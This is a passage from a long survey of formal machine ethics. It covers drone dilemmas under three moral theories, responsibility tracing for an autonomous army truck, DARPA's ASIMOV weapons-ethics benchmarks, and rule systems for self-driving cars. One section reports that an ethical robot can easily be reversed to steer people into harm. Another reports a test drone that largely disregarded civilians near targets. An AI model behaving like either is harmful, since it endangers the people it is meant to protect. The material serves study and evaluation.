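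They then compared the rules with a model they had discussed with experts in the field. The robot's rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. After adding this factor, they ran two reference cases. The experts expected a score above 0.7 in each, but the program scored 0.72 in one and 0.64 in the other. The structural check had correctly shown that the original rules fitted together, but it could not detect a missing factor.

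### Three theories and one drone

Even when the facts are certain and the words precise, a designer has to decide which moral theory the machine will apply. In *Embedded ethics*, Vincent Bonnemains, Claire Saurel and Catherine Tessier of ONERA, a French research centre, wrote three theories as formulas and applied them to the same dilemmas. Under each theory, a decision is acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

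- The utilitarian version accepts a decision if its good results are better than those of the alternative and its bad results are less bad.
- The deontological version ignores results. Designers label each decision good, neutral or bad, and only bad ones are unacceptable.
- The double-effect version rejects bad decisions, harm used as a means, and harm out of proportion to the benefit.

In the drone dilemma, an enemy launcher is targeting a strategic ammunition factory. An allied drone is flying to destroy the launcher when the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, in which case the missile will harm the civilians.

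| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man in front of the trolley | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Let the trolley hit five people | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how the program compares sets of effects |

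The utilitarian verdict on the drone depends on an added assumption that any human interest outranks any material one. Without it, the program can't compare civilians with a factory and leaves both decisions undetermined. The assumption also implies that a bruise outweighs the factory. The deontological verdict follows directly from the designers' decision to label both options good.

Double effect forbids the drone from blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. This result depends on listing the loss of the drone as a harm. If the designers had listed it as neutral, all three conditions would have been met and the drone would have been allowed to block the missile. The authors asked whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake.

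The last entry in the table depends on a technical choice between two rules for comparing sets of effects. The designers assumed that harm to the civilians is in proportion to saving the factory. The first rule requires each harm to be in proportion to at least one benefit, so the drone may destroy the launcher. The second requires each benefit to have some harm in proportion to it, and it forbids the attack because harming people is out of proportion to keeping a drone undamaged. Oddly, the attack is unacceptable under the second rule because it has an extra benefit, the drone's survival.

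*Embedded ethics* recommends consulting several theories to get a wider view of a situation. But somebody must then combine the verdicts, and a simple majority vote does not work well. It would reject both choices in the trolley case. In the drone case, it would either favour blocking the missile or allow both decisions, depending on the same technical choice.

Dyoub and Lisi preferred to set aside general theories and ask ethicists, lawyers and the people affected for guidelines for one field. This is easier in professions that already have agreed duties, such as medicine.

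The best defence of formalisation is that it locates these disagreements, which it did not create. A commander who disagrees with the drone's verdict can find the line that lists the loss of the drone as a harm and change it.

### Whether judgement fits into rules

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published an argument against autonomous weapons that, if correct, would defeat most of the programs described so far. They argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgement and that a machine can only follow a list of rules, so no machine can exercise moral judgement.

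The way rules break down supports the first premise. However carefully people word a rule, they sooner or later meet a case in which following it would be plainly wrong, and they often recognise this without consulting another rule. "Brake for people" needs an exception for decoys. That exception needs another for a child whom insurgents have pushed into the road, and so on. *Embedded ethics* raises a similar difficulty, that somebody has to model every exception in a logic that allows them. It describes ethics as mostly a process of thinking through each case as it arises.

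Critics can dispute the second premise by pointing to machines that learn from cases. Michael and Susan Anderson's program GenEth, for example, uses cases to work out general principles. In another abstract for the 2023 conference, the logician John Horty announced a hybrid method that he and Ilaria Canavotto had developed from ideas in legal theory and in research on AI and law. Courts have long dealt with unforeseen cases by comparing them with earlier ones.

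If a program that learns counts as a rule-follower just because it is still a list of instructions, the first premise becomes much harder to defend. The premise would then have to mean that no computation could match human judgement, which is a far stronger claim than that nobody can write morality down in sentences.

A more modest reply is that the first premise is true but doesn't matter for V0. A supply truck needs only rules for a few dozen situations on a known route at low speed, and a safe default for the rest. It may also do better than a person with good judgement who is frightened or tired. The soldiers at the checkpoint in the US Army's manual had human judgement and still killed civilians. This reply is fairly strong for a depot or an empty desert road, but gets weaker as the surroundings become more varied.

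Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argued that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even if its rules are perfect. That may affect how people should judge the act, but it would not change what happens to the man in the road.

Language models offer another way to avoid the problem because they accept rules written in ordinary sentences. A model could translate the rules into logic for a theorem prover, or judge each case directly. Batzorig and colleagues suggested the second use, in which a model classifies a running machine's actions by the norms they violate, but left it for future work.

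Small translation errors add up. Suppose a model translates each rule correctly 98% of the time, an invented figure, and its errors are independent. Its chance of translating a book of 39 rules without error is 0.98³⁹, or about 45%. At 99.9% per rule, the chance is about 96%. A consistency check would catch only some errors. If the model turned "you may stop in an emergency" into "you must stop in an emergency", the rules might still be consistent, but insurgents could halt the convoy at any time by creating an emergency.

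Using a model to translate is safer because people can review the translation before departure. A model that judges cases directly might handle exceptions nobody listed, but its judgments would lack the proof that made formal reasoning attractive.

### Turning a helper into an attacker

A reasoner that works as intended can still be misused. In 2018 Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield reported three experiments in which they easily modified an ethical robot so that it competed with people or behaved aggressively towards them.

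To save a person, the consequence engine has to predict which of the robot's actions will leave that person in danger. If the sign of the human's score is reversed, the same predictions identify the most harmful action. In Winfield's example of the hole in the ground, the reversed robot could stand still and let the person fall in. If the person were about to walk safely past the hole, the robot could use its ability to intercept people and steer them towards the hole.

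Logical rules are just as easy to reverse, as the misnumbered ranking for the aircraft with failed brakes showed.

Engineers can make tampering harder with two-key permission, signed orders or, as Englert and colleagues proposed, a secret digital key in tamper-resistant hardware. These measures work mainly against thieves and enemies. They don't stop an owner who holds the keys. Englert and colleagues worried most about owners, and predicted that the most powerful users would deliberately program machines to cross legal and moral limits. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation and governance as well as engineering.

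Any truck that can detect pedestrians to avoid them can also aim at them, so the danger is not limited to ethical machines. An ethical reasoner adds to the risk mostly when it models what people believe and intend, because an attacker could use that model to deceive them.

Englert and colleagues also foresaw a subtler abuse, in which a government whose robot has killed the wrong people blames the halting problem and calls the deaths provably unavoidable. The theorem shows that every program of a certain kind fails on some input, but this doesn't mean that the robot had to fail on the input it was given.

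## Tracing responsibility and testing ethical performance

A government that blamed the halting problem for a killing would be shifting responsibility from people to a machine. St Amant and colleagues analysed the convoy case to show how investigators could trace responsibility back to people. They argued that a robot cannot be responsible for what it does, now or in the foreseeable future, so someone else must always answer for V0.

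### Whether a robot can be responsible

They began with the philosopher Kenneth Himma's account of moral agency, in which a moral agent freely chooses its acts and knows right from wrong. They added that others must be able to ask the agent to justify itself, and to praise or blame it for the answer. A robot might meet much of this standard, since it can choose between actions and could explain its choices, but they gave two arguments against counting it as a moral agent.

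The first, which they took from computer scientist Drew McDermott, is that nothing matters to a robot. To show why this is a problem, they imagined a man called John who knows right from wrong and has behaved perfectly so far, but cannot care about anything. People would worry about having John around. Punishing him might change his behaviour, but he would not care about being punished, and neither would V0.

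The example doesn't quite support the conclusion. If John ran over a pedestrian, most people would hold him responsible, and his indifference would probably make them blame him more. A footnote also undermines the argument, because it counts amoral agents like John as moral agents, while the main text distinguishes the two.

The second argument is about identity. Investigators looking for the truck that hit the man may find an exact copy, the same truck with newer software, or a truck whose decisions depend on servers and databases shared with many others. If the army then updates every truck, it in effect blames trucks that hit nobody for what they would have done in V0's place. St Amant and colleagues compared this to a neighbourhood where most drivers roll through a stop sign. If a child runs out in front of one of them, people blame that driver and not the others, who were just as negligent.

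But armies also retrain all their drivers after one has an accident, and nobody treats the training as blame. A serial number and a record of software versions would identify the truck that hit the man, though a decision made on a shared server would be harder to attribute to one truck. The second argument depends largely on the first. St Amant and colleagues conceded that the identity problem leads back to caring, because a truck that apologised and promised to do better would lose nothing by doing so.

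Peter Asaro and John Sullins, among others, have argued that today's robots can be moral agents to a limited extent. According to St Amant and colleagues, a robot passes Sullins's test if observers cannot explain its behaviour without attributing moral dispositions to it. The test doesn't require the robot to care, but a truck with a formal ethical reasoner would still fail, because observers could explain its behaviour from its rules, facts and proof. A truck running on an opaque neural network would come closer to passing, but that seems a poor reason to hold it more responsible.

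For an army, the dispute over the truck's agency matters only if blaming the truck reduces the blame on someone else. A defender of limited agency can avoid this by holding the truck responsible in addition to the people behind it.

### Who answers for each event

Those people act long before the harm and often far from it. St Amant and colleagues therefore proposed two criteria for holding a person accountable for a robot's behaviour:

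1. **Foresight.** The person could have predicted the moral implications of the behaviour, including the limits of what the robot can do.
2. **Alternatives.** The person could have considered other options when there was a risk of a bad result.

Nobody is accountable for a result they had no fair opportunity to foresee or prevent, but ignorance alone is no excuse. Three groups may be accountable: *command*, who plan and run the operation; *technical* staff, who build and check the robot; and *protocol* staff, who design the procedures and training for working with it.

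The table applies this to the eight events. St Amant and colleagues didn't discuss events 3 and 4 separately, so those rows are inferences from their criteria.

| Event | What could have gone differently | Who may be accountable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The man steps out | He could have waited | No one behind the robot, which doesn't control him |
| 2. V0 detects him | V0 could have missed him | No one, if a sudden dust storm hid him; command, if conditions were as expected; technical staff, if they hadn't told the commander about the sensors' limits |
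| 3. V0 strikes him | V0 could have been slower, or braked earlier | Command for the speed and the order to keep moving; technical staff for the software's decision |
| 4. V0 brakes to a halt | The brakes could have failed | Technical staff |
| 5. V0 reports the collision | The report could have been wrong, or the crews could have misread it | Technical staff for its content; protocol staff for training people to use it |
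| 6. V0 detects no gunfire | V0 could have missed an attack | Technical staff |
| 7. V0 sends a summary | As for event 5 | As for event 5 |
| 8. The driver goes back to help | He could have stayed away | The driver, and protocol staff for his training |

Event 3 injures the man. The commander could foresee it, because he had warned the crews about pedestrians cutting into the convoy. He could also have chosen a lower speed, at which V0 could have stopped in a much shorter distance. If he chose the higher speed knowing this, most of the responsibility is his. If the engineers had understated V0's stopping distance, much of it is theirs. If headquarters set a timetable that he could meet only at the higher speed, some of it belongs to headquarters.

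The list of eight events starts when the man steps out, so it includes none of these decisions. An investigation that started at that point would miss the choice of speed.

An attack would make responsibility harder to trace. If V0 had detected gunfire, the commander's prepared plans would have applied, and the convoy driver might have chosen between them. St Amant and colleagues did not analyse this case because the people involved would find it much harder to predict what V0 would face. They also left open how to decide whether a particular person is in fact accountable, which depends on weighing the evidence. They did the analysis by hand. They suggested that a program could do it using an event calculus, but were unsure whether the computation would be manageable.

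### A flight recorder for decisions

Tracing responsibility requires a record of what the robot detected and decided. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. According to St Amant and colleagues, it would store data from the robot's sensors and actuators and the internal state of its AI system, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision after an accident. Winfield and Jirotka held that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, especially a harmful one.

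In V0, the sensor record would show whether the cameras had picked up the man, and the internal record would show whether the software had classified him as a person. If the software had ordered full braking and the wheels kept turning, investigators would check the brakes. If it had never ordered braking, they would check its rules. A formal reasoner could store the proof it used, but a neural network's internal state may be millions of numbers that are hard for anyone to interpret.

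Engineers would still have to turn continuous data into separate events such as "V0 detects the pedestrian", which St Amant and colleagues regarded as a problem in itself. The box covers only the truck, not what the engineers told the commander about stopping distances, so judging foresight also requires the test reports, the briefing and the signed order.

The technical standard IEEE 7001 sets testable levels of transparency, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). An army could use these levels to specify what information a supplier's recorder must provide.

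### What ASIMOV tries to measure

A black box helps only after something has gone wrong. DARPA, the US military research agency behind the triage programme, wants to judge systems before deployment. In January 2024 it invited bids for a programme named after Isaac Asimov, described in DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). Contractors have to measure how ethically difficult a use of an autonomous system is and how ready a particular system is for that use, but they don't build the systems.

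The test is modelled on technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to rate how mature a technology is. Contractors start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI, that it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They divide each principle into smaller parts until they reach something a simulator can record, such as whether a target is on a no-strike list. The system must also have "test ports" that reveal the steps in its reasoning, so a complete black box can't be tested. An advisory group comments on ethical, legal and social implications.

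The programme has two phases of 12 months, and DARPA set targets for the benchmarks themselves:

| Measure | Meaning | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios and systems the benchmark can assess | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it gives the correct level despite slight changes | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far contractors can reduce the inputs and still keep 90% of Phase I coverage | – | Not yet set |

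DARPA's worked example measures repeatability by counting how many of 50 similar scenarios get the same score. A benchmark that gave every weapon the highest score would therefore be perfectly repeatable. Small differences between scenarios can also matter morally. At 50 km/h, V0 can stop for a man 27 metres ahead but not for one 25 metres ahead, so a good benchmark should treat the two cases differently.

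DARPA concentrated on autonomous weapons because it considered them the hardest case. Its list of things to observe includes target identification, collateral damage and the ability to disengage. A supply truck raises other questions, such as whether to stop for a casualty, which the list does not cover.

### Seven contracts

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024), and Kitware (2024) valued its own at $3.9 million.

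CoVar's software, GEARS, represents scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of things and the relations between them. A simulator from Duality AI turns the graphs into scenes. CoVar's chief technology officer told Business Wire that the company was defining "a new mathematics of ethics". According to a later company release in the Manchester Times, GEARS can test human decisions as well as automated ones, which would allow a machine's score to be compared with a person's.

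Defence Industry Europe reported in *Saab and MIT Partner with DARPA on ASIMOV Programme* that Saab is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. UNSW leads the project "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems" with Arizona State University. Deane-Peter Baker, the project's leader, told ASU News that international discussion had so far been too general for evaluating any particular system.

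On the original timetable, Phase II would end around late 2026. In January 2026, DARPA's web page for the programme, *ASIMOV*, still described only its aims. Two papers by contractors' teams give a better idea of progress. Neither names ASIMOV, but their subjects match the programme's, and one credits DARPA funding while the other credits the US Defense Department.

### A drone that ignored bystanders

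*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) divides the Pentagon's five principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observations. It gives each observation a difficulty from 0 to 100 and a "confidence" equal to the share of runs in which the system passes.

In the paper's example, the difficulty of recognising a vehicle is rated on rain, fog, the drone's altitude and the hours until noon. REBAR takes the lowest of these ratings as the overall difficulty, on the grounds that a pass proves no more than that. Thick fog at noon therefore counts as very easy, and a drone that fails in it appears to have failed an easy test. These factors also measure only how hard it is to see, although on a clear day V0 would see the man well and still not know whether he was a decoy.

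The scores can also mislead when read without the confidence values. Suppose a system faces three observations with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes all three, it scores 30 with 100% confidence, because REBAR takes the lowest difficulty passed. If it fails only the easiest, its score rises to 50, with 67% confidence. Diller and colleagues chose this method to keep passes and failures separate.

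Researchers tested a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations that varied in factors such as the number of civilians and their distance from the target. The drone classified bystanders and targets well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in the easier configurations, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

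This result is useful because it distinguishes errors in recognition from errors in decision-making. The drone recognised the civilians but mostly disregarded them. This is unsurprising because the paper's conditions for engaging a target concern how reliably the drone has identified it and don't mention bystanders. An engineer could probably have predicted the failure by reading the rules, but an army buying a more complicated system would need a test to find a similar failure.

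Diller and colleagues acknowledged that breaking principles down in this way takes experts a great deal of work, and that a simulator can't measure some things, such as the reliability of a physical kill switch.

### Weights that change the answer

To give a weapon one overall score, somebody has to decide how much weight each ethical consideration gets. In the UNSW paper *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) tried to derive the weights from simulation data. They scored two invented scenarios on two attributes, protecting friendly forces and proportionality. On average, the first scored 15 for protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second scored 8 and 10. A higher total means the scenario is more suitable for using the weapon.

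| How the weights are derived | Weight on protection | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From how each attribute varies | 0.54 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| From how far the data depart from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| From how each attribute differs from the rest | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

If *w* is the weight on protection, the totals are 4 + 11*w* and 10 − 2*w*, so the ranking reverses at *w* = 6/13, or about 0.46. Akay and colleagues took the reversal as a reason to include human judgement. But the method that includes human judgement gives more weight to whatever surprised the expert, which may not be what matters most.

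Their starting point is also troubling. They reasoned that casualties that are high in every scenario do little to distinguish between scenarios and should get less weight. A weapon would then be penalised less for killing many civilians if it did so in every scenario. The first formula also doesn't follow the paper's own principle that an attribute should count for less if its variance is similar across scenarios. Protection has the more similar variances (7 and 2.5, against 1 and 4 for proportionality) but gets the higher weight.

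### Whether ethical readiness is measurable

ASIMOV's manager, T. J. Klausutis, told DARPA's news service, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Peter Asaro, whom St Amant and colleagues cited as a defender of limited machine agency, told The New Republic that ethics isn't quantitative. He said people develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by making poor decisions and learning from them, and he did not think billions of practice runs could replace that. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, replied in effect that it would be useful to find out, but she didn't claim that DARPA believed a computer could capture ethics.

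A philosopher whose team had lost its bid objected that Raytheon, now part of RTX, would help set the ethical tests for weapons it might build. Asaro answered that arms manufacturers decide such things anyway. That hardly justifies paying them to do it, although outsiders could at least check the tests if DARPA publishes the work and releases the tools as promised.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, treats benchmarks as necessary but unable to settle questions of moral responsibility or lawful action. This view also fits ASIMOV. A test can show how often a drone marks targets near civilians, because people have agreed that it shouldn't. They haven't agreed on how many soldiers' lives justify a risk to one pedestrian, so an overall readiness score would largely reflect the weights its designers chose.

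### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms with a remote operator or a crew. Such weapons must pass reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

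V0 appears to fall outside the directive because it has no weapon and no targets. The directive would probably cover V0 if the army mounted a gun on it. A truck whose software drove on because it had classified the man as an insurgent is a harder case, since the software would arguably have selected a target and used the truck as the weapon. The law of war applies to V0 whether or not the directive does, as do the Pentagon's five AI principles, which aren't limited to weapons.

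The directive is likely to change. In May 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael told a Senate hearing that it "absolutely needs updating". A presidential memorandum in June then gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a replacement. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again.

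The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quoted the new text's description of future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A new weapons directive could reflect that shift without covering braking decisions by autonomous trucks.

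## Formal rules for civilian vehicles

Makers of civilian self-driving cars have already had to write rules for braking and similar decisions. A car's planner, the software that chooses its path, has to decide how closely to follow, when to pull out and how much room to leave a cyclist. Trolley problems are rare in traffic, but each of these routine decisions slightly raises or lowers somebody's risk. Much of the civilian work therefore expresses duties as quantities that a planner can compute many times a second.

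### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance company, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. They thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, and calculated that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software would require driving those miles again.

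Even a very long test can mislead, because a car that averages one fatal accident per million hours still has about a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one. Simulation doesn't remove this problem, because someone then has to show that the simulated drivers react to the new software as real drivers would.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also ruled out promising that a car would never be in an accident. On a busy motorway, a car with others on every side can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it. They promised instead that it would never cause an accident, and based this on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Put into everyday language, the duty becomes five rules:

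1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, and don't take it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

### The safe following distance

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two vehicles driving in the same direction:

> d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

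Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear vehicle and v_f is the speed of the front vehicle. The rear vehicle has a response time ρ before it brakes, and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front vehicle brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers while responding, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front vehicle's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

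Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the rear one may accelerate at 2 m/s² while it responds. The table uses illustrative values for the other parameters.

| Response time | Rear braking | Front braking | Distance while responding | Rear braking distance | Front stopping distance | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 21 m | 60.5 m | 25 m | 56.5 m |
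| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 21 m | 30.3 m | 25 m | 26.3 m |
| 0.1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 2 m | 51 m | 25 m | 28 m |
| 0.1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 2 m | 25.5 m | 25 m | 2.5 m |

Faster reactions or stronger brakes alone roughly halve the gap, and together they almost eliminate it. But the gap of 2.5 m is safe only if the assumption about the front vehicle is true. If that vehicle can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m instead of 25 m, and the rear vehicle hits it. Assuming a higher value of *B* prevents this but makes the car drive more cautiously. With no limit on *B*, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would require a gap of 81.5 m in the first row. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values, since they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

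When the gap becomes too small, the rear vehicle must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate by no more than *a* during its response time, must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again, and may not set off if it has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is inductive. If the gap is safe now, the proper response guarantees no collision before the next safe moment or a full stop.

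*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete choices with continuous motion, and proved that no collision occurs. The method also extends the proof to Python code that can run in a simulator.

A car surrounded by traffic applies the RSS rules to each neighbouring vehicle separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. This keeps the computation small, but it works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

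### What a car ought to bring about

The RSS rules are written in equations and ordinary English, so nobody could derive their logical consequences by machine. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated four RSS requirements into dominance act utilitarianism, a deontic logic by John Horty. The Rensselaer group had used Horty's work on agency for its hospital robots.

The logic represents the future as a branching tree. Each complete path through the tree is a history, and each history has a value. When a car chooses an action, it rules out some histories and leaves others open, because other road users also have choices. The definition of an obligation then takes three steps:

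- An action *guarantees* A if A is true in every history that the action leaves open.
- An action is *optimal* if no other action dominates it, meaning that no other action is better whatever the other road users do.
- The car *ought* to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), the earlier version of the work, gives the example of a car behind a slower one that can stay there or overtake in the oncoming lane. Suppose, with invented values, that every history in which the car stays is worth 8 to 10 and every history in which it overtakes is worth 1 to 7. Staying is then the only optimal action, so the car ought not to change lanes. If it pulls out anyway, it faces a new choice. The histories in which it soon returns to its lane are worth 5 to 7, and those in which it doesn't are worth 1 or 2, so it now ought to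 return. The logic derives this second duty from the same values, even though the car has broken the first.

The definition also creates unintended duties. If the car happens to use little energy in every history in which it stays in its lane, it has a duty to use little energy, even if energy did not affect the values.

### What the translation revealed about RSS

The rule against rear-end collisions can be read in two ways. It may require the car to guarantee that no such collision happens, which is hard over a long period because the car can't control what everyone else does. Or it may only require the car not to cause one deliberately. This second reading is easy to satisfy, because any action complies if it leaves some chance of avoiding the collision, however small. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore relied on a faster, lower-level controller to avoid collisions.

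The first formula for right of way required each car not to proceed unless every other car had given way. A car sliding on a wet road may be unable to stop. It can then satisfy the formula only if every other car gives way, so under the logic it has the strange duty of making them do so. The revised rule forbids a car to proceed without right of way. A separate duty requires the cars as a group to grant right of way to one of them, because otherwise they could all obey the rule by never moving.

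RSS also lets cars drive assertively, so they don't wait forever for a perfect gap. In 2020 the pair wrote this rule as an obligation not to deliberately wait for right of way. In 2021 they made it a permission, which seems a better reading of Mobileye's text and lets a cautious car wait.

Their most serious criticism is that RSS makes a car responsible only for collisions between itself and each neighbour, and ignores collisions between two neighbours. A car that brakes repeatedly may cause the driver behind to brake too, and a third driver may then run into the second. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so if RSS lets a car not refrain from facilitating such an accident, it lets the car facilitate it.

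The gap is real, but the proof covers fewer cases than the example suggests, because the formula applies only when the car's action guarantees the accident. In most traffic, the third driver could still brake in time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also left out the fourth and fifth rules because they found them too vague to formalise. The fifth, on avoiding accidents, might cover some of these cases if someone made it precise.

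### Checking which duties a car has

Engineers usually describe a controller as states and possible transitions, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a model checker that works on such a description. Each transition has a weight, such as the time left before a possible collision, and a formula combines the weights along a path into one value. For each action available at the start, the program finds the highest and lowest values that could result. It discards an action if another action's worst result is better than its best. An existing model checker, nuXmv, then tests whether every path that starts with a remaining action satisfies the duty.

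Suppose yielding leads to values from 6 to 9 and not yielding leads to values from −10 to 5, again with invented numbers. The program discards not yielding, so the car has a duty to yield. If the best result of not yielding rises from 5 to 7, the program keeps both actions and the duty disappears, even though not yielding can still end in disaster. The test does not account for how likely each result is.

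Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the program to a published controller that merges onto a motorway, cruises and exits. In almost every state, the controller had no duty to avoid collisions, because another car could always hit it. They then added a second car to the model that hits the first only if the second drives aggressively and the first doesn't yield. With enough weight on yielding, the controller had a duty to avoid a collision in the next step. With different weights, it lost that duty and gained permission to drive aggressively.

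The weights also affected an imagined ambulance that sometimes needs to leave the motorway early. The original controller permitted this, but a version weighted toward steady, courteous cruising did not. An engineer might never notice such a change by reading the weights, which is a good reason to run the check. But the program only establishes whether a controller has a duty, so someone still has to show that the car meets it.

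The logic also works poorly when every option is bad. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, acknowledged that the logic can't properly express true moral dilemmas or duties that nobody can fulfil. If a car has two equally good ways to swerve, the logic gives it no duty to choose either, only a duty to do whatever the two have in common.

### Which rule to break first

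Rulebooks are designed for cars that will sometimes have to break a rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Their company, nuTonomy, used it in its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that assigns a number to every possible course of events, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed limit rule might count the seconds the car spends above 45 km/h, so that a car that has to break the limit does so briefly. A rule against hurting people might measure the kinetic energy a crash transfers to human bodies.

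The rulebook then ranks the rules. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule it violates less. When every rule has its own rank, the planner gives up the least important rules first, much as the aircraft program Ethan does.

Censi and colleagues' main example is a parked vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The car has four possible paths, and 1 marks a violation:

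| Path | Blocked | Too close to the vehicle | Leaves the lane | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stop behind it | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| B. Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second shortest |
| C. Go round it | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second longest |
| D. Go round it more widely | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

Getting past ranks highest and path length lowest, with keeping a safe distance and staying in the lane between them. If the middle two rules are not ranked against each other, the rulebook ranks B above A and C above D but does not rank B against C. The car takes C if keeping a safe distance outranks staying in the lane, and B if the order is reversed. The group's planner produced the expected paths for both orderings.

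Regulators could fix a few priorities nationally and let manufacturers settle the rest. Censi and colleagues proved that adding a priority, or a new lowest-priority rule, never reverses a preference the rulebook already contains. A weighted sum can also combine rules of equal rank, allowing trade-offs that a strict ranking does not. For example, if distance strictly outranks lane keeping and is measured in centimetres, the car will cross the line to gain a single centimetre.

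In a second experiment, ranking collisions by legal liability changed which vehicle the car hit. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving towards it at 1 m/s. It could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it couldn't avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

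By these figures, the car is still moving at about 4 m/s when it hits the vehicle in its own lane. The second rulebook therefore makes the car accept a faster crash to avoid blame. This may help the manufacturer legally, but the people in both vehicles would probably prefer the slower crash. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their illustrative hierarchy and considered almost every priority below it open to debate. They argued that the rules on safety and liability should be set by regulation after public discussion, not by engineers.

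NuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited area. The group estimated that it would take about 200 to cover all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including one against frightening farm animals.

### Spreading risk among road users

A car can obey every traffic rule and still expose a cyclist to more risk than its passengers. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that accounts for how risk is distributed among everyone nearby. It generates many possible paths and estimates each person's risk on each path. It discards paths above a maximum acceptable risk if a safer one is available, chooses the remaining path that minimizes its objective function, and repeats the process at the next time step.

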